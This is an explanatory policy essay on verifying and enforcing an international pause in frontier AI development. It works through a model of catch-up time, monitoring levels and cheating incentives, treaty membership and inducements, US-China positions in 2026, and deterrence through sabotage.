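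In the talks for the 2015 Iran deal, American negotiators wanted to keep Iran's breakout time at one year for a decade or more. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) lists the limits they used. Iran could keep 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67%, and run 5,060 centrifuges of its least capable design. Before the deal, it had 12,000 kilograms, some enriched to nearly 20%, and 19,000 centrifuges. A smaller and less enriched stock takes more work to bring to weapons grade, and fewer centrifuges do that work more slowly. According to the Washington Institute, these and other measures raised the estimated breakout time from two or three months to more than a year.

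The IAEA's inspections have a similar purpose. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes the agency's stated objective, which is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". To be timely, detection must leave room for a response:

time to detect + time to respond < time for the violation to succeed

The response window is the time a violation takes to succeed minus the time a government needs to respond. If a violation takes 12 months to succeed and the government needs two months to respond, the window is 10 months, and a discovery in month 11 comes too late.

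How quickly a violation must be detected depends largely on what the violator must achieve to succeed. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* objects that the usual definition of breakout ends when the material for a weapon is ready, before the weapon is built. It also argues that Iran would be very unlikely to risk everything on a single untested bomb. Making several would take longer and give others more chance to notice and intervene. An AI agreement raises the same question, because a country that secretly moves slightly ahead of its rival may not gain anything important.

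### Catching a halted leader

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a model to calculate a response window for a pause in frontier AI. The model is meant to test proposals such as Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause for five years from 2035. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop making their AI more capable, but the follower secretly continues.

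The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it also learns from the leader, for example by training on the answers of the leader's models or copying its methods. Gan calls this learning diffusion. If both processes run at constant rates, the follower catches a halted leader in:

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

- T* is the catch-up time in months.
- G₀ is the gap in capability when the leader halts.
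- δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.
- a is the follower's progress each month from its own research.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. At first the follower gains 13.3 + 3.4 = 16.7 points a month, so it is six months behind at its current speed. But it takes 12 months to catch up, because diffusion slows as there is less left to learn. After six months the gap is still about 31 points and diffusion adds only about four points a month, so closing the rest takes another six months.

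The two main inputs are judgements rather than measurements. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote Plan A, estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses these figures to infer how much diffusion matters. If catching up takes 12 months, diffusion would supply 94% of the follower's progress under a four-month lead and 58% under an eight-month lead.

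In the full model, research also speeds up as AI improves and as compute grows. Gan adjusts the other parameters so that the catch-up time at the start of the pause is still 12 months, with diffusion supplying 81% of the follower's initial progress.

### What each country stands to gain

To assess whether the two governments would keep such an agreement, Gan gives each of them four possible payoffs, depending on which of them pause or advance. Surviving is worth 1, and control over the future that advanced AI would bring is worth another 4. The two countries share that control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe is 90% if both pause, 80% if one advances and 60% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

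| Outcome for a country | Payoff | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (C): both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 |
| Breakout (T): it advances and the other does not respond | 3.2 | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 |
| Race (R): both advance | 1.0 | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 |
| Waiting (S): it pauses while the other advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each would do best by advancing alone. Without monitoring, both therefore race and get 1.0.

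With an agreement, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses it. The level is the average number of findings a month that a secret project would produce. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m before the country decides whether to comply. If one country cheats and a finding arrives within the response window, w, the other restarts its programme and both end up in the race. If no finding arrives in time, the cheater gets the breakout payoff.

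Findings arrive at random, so the chance that none comes within the window is e^(−m × w). Cheating is no better than complying if:

e^(−m × w) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

The symbol ξ measures temptation. In the baseline it is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. Halving the window doubles the monitoring required.

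There is also a limit to how much monitoring each country will accept. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so a government will refuse any agreement whose monitoring costs more than 1.5. The highest acceptable level is 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. This gives a 49% chance of a finding within a year, the same as in the earlier example of four search methods that can fail together.

Combining the two limits gives the shortest window that can support an agreement:

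0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for it.

### Deterrence without much protection

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so deterrence requires 0.383 / 12, or 0.0319, findings a month. At that rate, a secret project would go undetected for 31 months on average, and the chance of catching it within the window is 32%.

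A 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating because a cheat has more to lose than to gain. Cooperation yields a payoff of 2.5, a successful breakout yields 3.2, and being caught yields 1.0. The expected gain from cheating (68% of 0.7) and the expected loss (32% of 1.5) are both about 0.48, so a government that weighs the odds this way has no reason to cheat.

A government might still cheat because it misjudges the odds, values control more highly than its rival assumed, or believes that the rival is already cheating. If it does, its breakout succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would take ln(10) / 12, or 0.192 findings a month, which is more than three times the highest rate either country would accept. At that highest acceptable rate, a breakout launched at the start would still succeed 51% of the time. In this example, the agreement can therefore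 remove the incentive to cheat, but it cannot offer much protection against a government that cheats anyway.

### Why the window shrinks

The limits on Iran's centrifuges and uranium stopped its breakout time from falling. A pause in AI development would not do this if countries kept building data centres. Gan assumes they do, with installed compute doubling every six months throughout the pause. Extra compute has diminishing returns in research, so quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability. Compute would quadruple in the first year of the pause, so if the follower broke out then, its own research would start at twice its original speed. Diffusion does not speed up in this way, so the catch-up time falls by less than half.

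| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so both countries would still accept the agreement at month 18 but not at month 24. The catch-up time reaches the critical window of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, deterring a breakout is still technically possible, but neither country gains enough to justify the effort. The capability gap stays the same throughout, so a government that monitored only the gap would have no warning.

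A fixed standard for detection fails for the same reason. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any secret project within a year. Finding a project ten months after its launch would be soon enough if it began at the start of the pause, but more than a month too late if it began at month 12. The standard would have to tighten over time, or the countries would have to plan an earlier restart.

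### What moves the date

The table shows how changes to the example affect Gan's end date. If a government needs time to restart its programme, the catch-up time has to cover both that delay and the critical window.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
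| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the first day, because the catch-up time never reaches 13.79 months. Halving the cost keeps cooperation supportable through month 31.8. After that, a breakout could not succeed before the example's 36-month pause ends, so the game no longer applies. Spending money now to make monitoring cheaper could therefore determine whether an agreement is possible.

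The time needed to restart is easier to overlook. A two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement by eight months, because each month of the pause cuts the catch-up time by only about a quarter of a month. Governments could reduce the delay by deciding in advance who may order a restart and on what evidence.

In the baseline of Gan's simulation, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, a 36-month pause carries a 1.6% risk of catastrophe instead of 2.3%. Cutting the 10% risk in the game by the same proportion raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to about 2.6. Breakout becomes less tempting by comparison, and both countries will pay for more monitoring. This benefit holds as long as verifying the safety research adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

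The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, since most projects will mix the two. It suggests requiring developers to publish the code and results, so that any advance in capability would also benefit their competitors.

The AI Futures Project recommends making all AI research public under Plan A, partly to make verification easier, but a rival country that was behind could learn from whatever the leader published. In the 100-point example, raising diffusion from 13.3% to 20% a month would cut the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to under 10. Better security slows diffusion, and Gan calculates that halving diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. The negotiators would have to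 decide whether easier verification was worth the shorter catch-up time.

### Rivals that are closer together

A follower with as much compute as the leader is harder to deter, even if it is six months behind, because it can advance at full speed through its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes. Gan finds that such a follower would catch up in 4.4 months, which is shorter than the critical window. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline, which neither country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but by the same equations it would last only about five months.

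When two countries have equal capability, a secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead, and no amount of monitoring could prevent that. An agreement is therefore possible only if a small lead does not matter, so Gan asks how large the lead must be before it becomes decisive. The table measures this lead by how many months of full-speed development it would take to make the same progress.

| Lead that is decisive (months of progress) | Response window after two years (months) | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
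|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.71 | Never |
| 9 | 2.72 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 3.86 | 12.4 |
| 18 | 6.52 | 22.8 |

At the start of the pause, the window equals the decisive lead, so an agreement between equals can begin only if that lead is at least 6.89 months. Nobody knows how large a lead in AI would be decisive. If six months of progress were enough to disable an opponent's weapons or networks, the baseline agreement could not start. If a decisive lead instead required AI that surpassed human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months to build in the model, the agreement could last almost two years.

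This matters for the timing of negotiations. If China made more of its own chips and relied less on American models, it would move from the baseline case towards the equal-compute case, and the response window would shrink even if China stayed six months behind.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan says that the values given to survival and control were chosen without evidence to guide them, and the result is sensitive to them. If both governments valued control at 8 instead of 4, the temptation would rise to 0.693 and the critical window to about 8.9 months, so cooperation would end at around month 11. The result also depends on how the countries expect to divide control. If the leader expected to win 60% of it in a race, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 2.9.

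The risks in the game are also milder than those in Gan's own simulation, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower break out than join a race, so its threat to restart is not believable and no monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. If development at full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the agreement lasts about three days.

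The model derives a response window for cheating by the follower, but Gan assumes a fixed 12-month window for cheating by the leader. There is no obvious reason for the leader's window to stay fixed when the leader's compute is also growing. If a leader's breakout becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, growing compute brings the end date forward from month 18.9 to month 12.4. The date does not change if the breakout becomes decisive only after 18 months' worth.

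The price of monitoring covers only resources, not the harm that inspections can do by exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle to arms control. Suppose the follower could afford 0.0556 findings a month but thought anything above 0.04 would reveal too much about its armed forces. The critical window would then be 0.383 / 0.04, or about 9.6 months, and cooperation would end around month 8. For a country with secret military projects in its data centres, the security limit could easily matter more than the financial one.

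Gan also assumes that every finding is true and that both sides can see it. In practice, monitoring produces false alarms, as tests of power sensors have shown, and governments cannot share some intelligence without exposing its source. A government that has to investigate an alarm before acting has less time left to respond.

The most serious difficulty is that the model counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the frozen leader. Suppose the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader notices nothing for the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but then loses the benefit of diffusion and advances through its own research at about 13% of the speed the leader could reach. When the leader restarts on schedule, it has 64 times as much compute as at the start. It reaches the end of the model's scale, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field,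 at month 39.6, before the follower does. If only arriving first counts, the breakout achieves nothing and the leader has little reason to fear it. The follower gains only if it can use its temporary lead, for instance to attack the leader's data centres or steal its work.

These problems make 18.9 months a poor guide to how long a real agreement would last. The finding that the response window shrinks as compute grows is better supported, since the window is shorter after two years in every case above where the rivals start with one. Doubling the length of the race from 18 to 36 months barely changes the baseline date, which moves from 18.9 to 19.1 months.

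### Whether a chip freeze would stop the clock

The window shrinks because the follower's research capacity grows during the pause, so an agreement that also froze chip production might keep it from shrinking. Gan does not examine such a freeze, but setting compute growth to zero in the model's equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months, whatever the date. An agreement worth keeping on the first day would then still be worth keeping years later, provided nothing else changed.

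The freeze would have to apply to total computing power, since a country could otherwise replace old chips with the same number of faster ones. It would also have to cover Chinese factories, whose output outsiders cannot count accurately. If the leader stopped production and the follower did not, the window would keep shrinking.

Even without new chips, better algorithms could have the same effect as more compute. Compute quadruples each year in the baseline, and a fourfold yearly improvement in algorithms would match that if efficiency gains count as extra compute. One of the rates discussed in the section on thresholds is tenfold a year. A pause would slow this progress but not end it, because both countries would stop the research behind much of it. The AI Futures Project expects people to keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models even if companies could use their chips only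 to serve customers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) warns that completely stopping progress in chips and algorithms could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

A freeze would also make cooperation less attractive, since both countries would give up the income from new data centres. On the model's scale, pausing reduces each country's payoff by 0.2. If the freeze reduced it by more than about a further 0.24, the critical window would exceed the 12 months assumed for the leader, and the agreement could not begin.

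However, the freeze would also keep chips from accumulating during a pause. Those chips could later train much stronger AI, and the AI Futures Project calls this unused capacity "dry tinder". In Gan's example, the leader needs only 3.6 months after the pause to make progress that would have taken 18 months before it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the agreement collapsed, the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a pause. The extra speed makes little difference if a race without an agreement would almost certainly have ended in disaster. But if a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow and the risk near 10%, the stored chips could make things far worse.

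A freeze would not remove chips that a country had already hidden. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's forecasters expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips and estimate that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's equation, a follower using 1.5% of its compute and adding no chips would reach the frozen frontier in about 33 months. The actual time may be longer, because the equation assumes the follower learns from the leader at full speed however few chips it has.

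With a 33-month window, deterring cheating would require about 0.012 findings a month, a little over a third of the rate needed at the start of the baseline pause. A country cheating with most of its data centres would succeed sooner but would be much easier to catch. With a freeze on new chips, the search for hidden sites could therefore be slower than the monitoring of declared sites and still deter cheating.

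## Participation, incentives and enforcement

Gan's model has only two countries, but a pause by the United States and China would also give every other country time to catch up. An agreement therefore has to include every country that could build the forbidden systems, or its members must be able to stop those it leaves out.

### How many states a limit needs

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates may be too low if, as in Gan's baseline, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

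The number of countries that matter also depends on how many chips it takes to train a dangerous system. Suppose that training one requires 10^26 FLOP today and that a government is willing to spend a year on it. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, the training run would need about 7,900 chips. MIRI puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or about $31,000 each. The table shows how the requirement would fall if the compute needed fell 3-fold or 10-fold a year and chip prices stayed the same.

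| Time from now | Chips needed, 3-fold yearly gain | Cost of chips | Chips needed, 10-fold yearly gain | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,900 | $250 million | 7,900 | $250 million |
| Two years | 880 | $28 million | 79 | $2.5 million |
| Four years | 98 | $3 million | 1 | $31,000 |

Many governments could already afford $250 million, so for now the main barriers are access to chips and a shortage of people who know how to use them. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and all the companies it names are American or Chinese. It also cites the head of an Amazon research lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. These barriers will weaken as engineers change jobs and methods spread. Once a hundred chips are enough, a university or a criminal group could break the limit in any country that failed to police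 it, and that becomes a bigger worry than a rival government's ambitions.

| Membership | What the members could control | What would remain uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Most frontier development today | Other countries' projects, and foreign suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines |
| These two and the main chip producers | The supply of advanced chips as well | Chips already sold to outsiders, and any new factories outsiders build |
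| Almost every state | Small projects too, if each government polices its own territory | Projects in states that police badly or cheat |

The middle option looks best for an agreement that begins soon, because it needs few signatures and would slow the spread of chips to outsiders. Taiwan's participation is a problem, however. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips there, but Beijing claims the island and would object to Taiwan joining as a state, so TSMC might have to take part through a contract instead.

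MIRI's proposed treaty would be open to every state but leave most decisions to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. These two could amend the treaty by agreement, while other members could only make recommendations. This would avoid the deadlocks of the talks on autonomous weapons, in which any of 128 states can block a proposal. However, other governments would have to accept limits that two rivals could rewrite without them. The Council could add states with significant power or leverage over AI, and chip producers could reasonably demand seats before signing.

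Companies could also be members. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms. The cartel would set standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that made military AI easy to tell from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe see low distinguishability between the two as a main obstacle to arms control. Firms would join to earn higher prices from governments, keep access to valuable markets and get state help with the cost of compliance. But the standards would not limit how capable either kind of AI became, so a cap on frontier development would need a separate agreement.

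### What each state gives up

| State | Main gain from a limit | Main loss | Possible inducement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Less risk of an AI catastrophe or a sudden advance by its rival | The chance to extend its lead, and income from better models | Reliable proof that the follower has stopped |
| Follower | The same safety, and protection from a leader that becomes dominant | The chance to catch up | Chips, access to models or security assurances |
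| Chip producer | A say in rules that its exports make enforceable | Sales of chips and chipmaking machines | Guaranteed purchases or compensation |
| State without a frontier developer | Protection from dangers that it cannot control | A possible route into the industry | Access to models and computing power |

The country that is ahead in AI and the one that is behind can object to the same clause for opposite reasons. MIRI lists the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of its proposal. Chinese officials could object that a freeze would make that lead permanent, because existing American models would remain in use. Each objection depends on a forecast of who would win if the race continued. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

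A calculation shows why such optimism matters. Suppose control over advanced AI is worth 100. The leader thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a race, and the follower puts its own chance at 50%. Both also see a 10% risk that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves nothing. The leader then expects 0.9 × 70 = 63 from racing, and the follower expects 0.9 × 50 = 45. An agreement would have to provide 108 in total to match what both expect from racing, but there is only 100 to divide.

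If both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, the leader expects 49 without a deal and the follower expects 35. Many divisions would satisfy both, including 60 for the leader and 40 for the follower. Given these beliefs about who would win, a deal becomes possible once the perceived risk reaches about 17%. This calculation assumes that an agreement removes the danger and that both sides keep their promises about sharing control, so a real deal would require a higher perceived risk. Negotiators could also make a deal easier to reach, without raising the perceived risk, by showing one side that it had overestimated its chances of winning.

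### Paying states to join

MIRI suggests offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions if these incentives fail. Chips are the most obvious incentive for China, as the follower, but also the most dangerous. They would compensate China for giving up the race, but would also allow a faster Chinese breakout. Members could reduce this danger by putting the chips in monitored data centres and allowing only inference on them.

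Access to American models would involve less risk, because the supplier could run them in its own data centres and keep the weights. But the supplier could also switch off the service during a dispute. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society as saying that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a technological chokepoint. An inducement that creates one would be worth little to Beijing. Beijing also has reason to be cautious because Iran lost its American sanctions relief in 2018 despite complying. Benefits that arrive early and are hard to take back, such as monitored chips on the follower's soil, are therefore more persuasive than promises of future access.

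A security assurance would address a different fear, that the leader might use its existing AI to disarm the follower. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most tasks, would not enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect important systems from networks, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If Fearon is right, China's nuclear weapons already protect it better than any American promise could. Karl Mueller objects in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe, so an assurance may still help if Chinese leaders doubt Fearon's conclusion.

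States without frontier developers have competing offers. Xi has called for a global AI governance framework among the Global South and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. A treaty could hardly let China keep giving away its most capable models, because nobody could recall the copies or control their further training. An American and Chinese coalition would need to replace that offer with something similar, such as free use of approved models in shared data centres.

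Some inducements should go to people rather than governments. In 1994, several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful research. MIRI cites it as a precedent for supporting AI researchers whose work a treaty would ban. Unemployed specialists would be natural recruits for a secret project, and paying 5,000 of them would cost little compared with the data centres they now use.

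### Where Washington and Beijing stand

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The next day, a Chinese state newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook". On 14 September, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". According to WYSO, Trump rejected calls for his administration to slow AI down as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

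Beijing was rejecting a plan that would have China slow down while remaining short of chips. Guo's reported remarks do not show how Beijing would respond to an equal limit on both countries. Lee thinks Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could mean while Washington restricted China's computing power. That question became more pressing on 16 November, when the Trump administration tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

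At the APEC summit three days later, Xi repeated that AI should remain under human control. Trump told the meeting that AI was almost entirely good but needed careful handling, and that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of it, according to the Brazilian report *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, published by Veja. Xi's position is more favorable to international rules, but the principle of human control concerns how people use AI and does not commit China to any limit on how capable its models become. Neither leader has proposed such a limit.

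Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in America's lead. That confidence also makes a freeze less attractive to Trump, since he has little reason to stop if he expects to win.

There is a good case for treating these positions as fixed. Trump said much the same in September and November, and his chip policy matches his words. China has invested in catching up and thinks it can. Cooperation between the two governments is fragile even on ordinary trade, where their current truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key test was whether the leaders' earlier agreements became working arrangements. The two governments have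 not yet decided how to report an accident to each other, so they are a long way from opening their data centres.

The case against starts from the fact that both positions depend on beliefs that could change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out how supporters of a race rank the possible outcomes for each country:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 |
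| Neither country races | 3 |
| Both race | 2 |
| Only its rival races | 0 |

Only the order of these values matters. The order is the same as in Gan's game without monitoring, so both countries race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this ranking rests on underestimating the dangers of racing, which include losing control of AI and provoking a preventive war, and overestimating the benefit of winning, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. If racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, a country does best by holding back as long as it expects its rival to do the same. They accept that racing may make sense if the rival is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, partly because each country's behaviour affects the other's.

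The argument shows that a race is avoidable in principle, but it is no evidence that Trump or Xi sees the dangers this way. Positions on arms control have changed before, as when Soviet leaders accepted inspections they had long refused. Designers should therefore assume that talks in the next few months will produce no limit on frontier AI, but they should not rule one out during the years it would take to build verification equipment. A serious accident or a new president could shift either government's position before engineers could install the sensors.

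### Which threats are believable

MIRI's draft has the most detailed enforcement procedure. A state that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is inadequate, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the accused state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes, and the draft describes them as a last resort.

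This is quick for diplomacy, but a site with 10,000 chips could exceed the draft's training limit in three days, before its explanation was due. The delay may be tolerable for a single run, because one run would probably not produce a superintelligence. It would be much more serious if the violator already had an advanced model and needed only a little more training, so the draft lets members skip the earlier steps in an emergency.

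The voting rule is a bigger weakness. The Council orders inspections by consensus, so while the United States and China are its only members, either can block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires a large majority to stop an inspection. MIRI compensates by having both countries run their own verification and allowing any member to take Protective Actions on credible evidence, which the Council reviews afterwards. Enforcement against either country would therefore depend on what the other was willing to do alone.

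| Threat | Against a state that imports its chips | Against the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Denying new chips | Strong over several years, weak at first | Weak, since one designs the leading chips and the other already faces restrictions |
| Economic sanctions | Painful but not always decisive | Expensive for both sides, and either can veto UN sanctions |
| Resuming development | Little effect on a state with no frontier programme | Believable if a race seems better than letting the violator advance alone |
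| Sabotage or military force | Believable, with precedents | Could start a war between nuclear powers |

Denying chips works slowly as a penalty because a country that violates the agreement can keep using the chips it has. The United States has also already used much of this threat by restricting chip exports to China. It would have to relax these controls before it could threaten to restore them, and accept that China would gain computing power in the meantime.

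Sanctions have a mixed record. They helped bring Iran to a nuclear agreement in 2015, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and continued its programme despite the UN sanctions that followed. A government that expected its survival to depend on AI would probably respond to sanctions more like North Korea than Iran.

The natural threat between two leading powers is to resume development, which requires nobody else's permission. Under the racing view's ranking, this threat is believable because a race is worth 2 and standing by is worth 0. But a government that fears a race enough to sign a treaty may also fear it too much to restart one, as in Gan's high-risk case. A limited response could help. If the violator trained a model three times larger than the treaty allowed, the other members could permit themselves one of the same size and then stop.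 This would deny the violator its advantage without starting a full race, although the world would still have more dangerous models.

MIRI's precedents for using force are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Under the draft, members would not treat a justified Protective Action as an act of aggression, but a clause signed years earlier might not reassure a nuclear power whose data centres had been attacked.

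MIRI mentions a less violent option, in which the two main powers install switches in each other's chip clusters and can use them to shut the clusters down permanently. The threat would be quick to carry out and would kill nobody directly. However, a hacker could trigger the switches, or a nervous official could use them by mistake, and China has already objected to the idea of American chips that can be disabled remotely. Both governments would have to expose the same share of their computing power, because one with less at risk could use its switches more freely.

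The draft also tries to stop states from withdrawing to escape its restrictions. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove or disable its AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment. A state that leaves to build advanced AI is unlikely to give these up, and members could then enforce the clause only by using force. The clause may also discourage states from joining, because joining would mean putting their chips where others could find and destroy them.

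### Deterrence through sabotage

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper presents MAIM as a counterpart of mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

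Suppose China learns of an American project to fully automate AI research, which might produce a superintelligence within months. Chinese leaders may expect to lose their independence if the project succeeds, or to suffer with everyone else if the Americans lose control of the superintelligence. Either way, they have reason to stop the project. They could begin with espionage and quiet tampering, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and finally threaten to destroy the building. If American leaders foresee this, they gain nothing by starting the project.

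The threat of attack can deter bids for AI dominance only if each state can detect a dangerous project early enough to act. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects espionage to make this possible. Rivals also need a shared understanding of the red line, so that no state mistakes a company's work on a chatbot for a bid for dominance and attacks it. They must also keep escalation under control. The paper recommends explaining the steps of escalation in advance, building data centres away from cities, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

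Each assumption is open to doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that states may misread each other's signals and that sabotage may do too little damage. They also expect deterrence to work only for a time, although they accept that the delay could be useful. An attack that destroys a fifth of the chips used in a four-month training run, for example, may not do enough damage, because the remaining chips can finish the run in five months. Even destroying the whole building would not remove copies of the weights stored elsewhere or the engineers' knowledge. The threat also weakens as projects get smaller, because smaller sites are harder to find.

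States are likely to misread each other because the decisive events would happen inside a laboratory. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals have. She concludes that faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that competition for speed leads developers to neglect safety and security, and warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Kreps's argument also applies to a treaty that pauses development just below a dangerous level of ability. The pause would prolong the uncertain period, so the treaty would need inspections good enough to keep suspicion from growing.

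Mueller describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: protecting the project so that an attack would fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the potential attacker. He argues that MAIM needs projects to remain vulnerable, but any government that fears sabotage has reason to bury, disperse or conceal its data centres. If this works, its rivals can no longer target the project and lose much of their information about it. Retaliation is also hard to threaten when nobody can prove who carried out a cyberattack, so states may use covert sabotage too often for the standoff to remain stable.

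Hendrycks and colleagues say that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage threatening projects, and that strategists should stabilize this situation, as their predecessors did with nuclear deterrence. They deny that they are calling for attacks, and they reject proposals to seize a monopoly on superintelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a similar regime in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and add that governments could increase both their visibility into rival projects and their ability to sabotage them until the standoff was stable.

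The first reply is convincing about motives, since describing a threat is different from recommending it, but it does not show that the standoff would hold. Greater visibility would help with most of the objections. Better weapons for sabotaging data centres are less clearly useful, because they would also tempt a state to cripple a rival's ordinary AI industry.

### Sabotage or a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want many of the abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a strong objection to a moratorium that nobody can check. A verified treaty would reduce the suspicion, but armed forces would still want the technology.

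| Parameter | MAIM | Negotiated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What is restricted | Projects that a rival sees as a bid for dominance | Activities that the text defines |
| Threshold | Whatever would provoke sabotage, which rivals may judge differently | An agreed amount of compute or level of capability |
| Compute visibility | Satellites and spies | The same, with declarations and inspections |
| Verifiability of use | Intelligence from inside the project | Sensors, records and re-run work, as well as intelligence |
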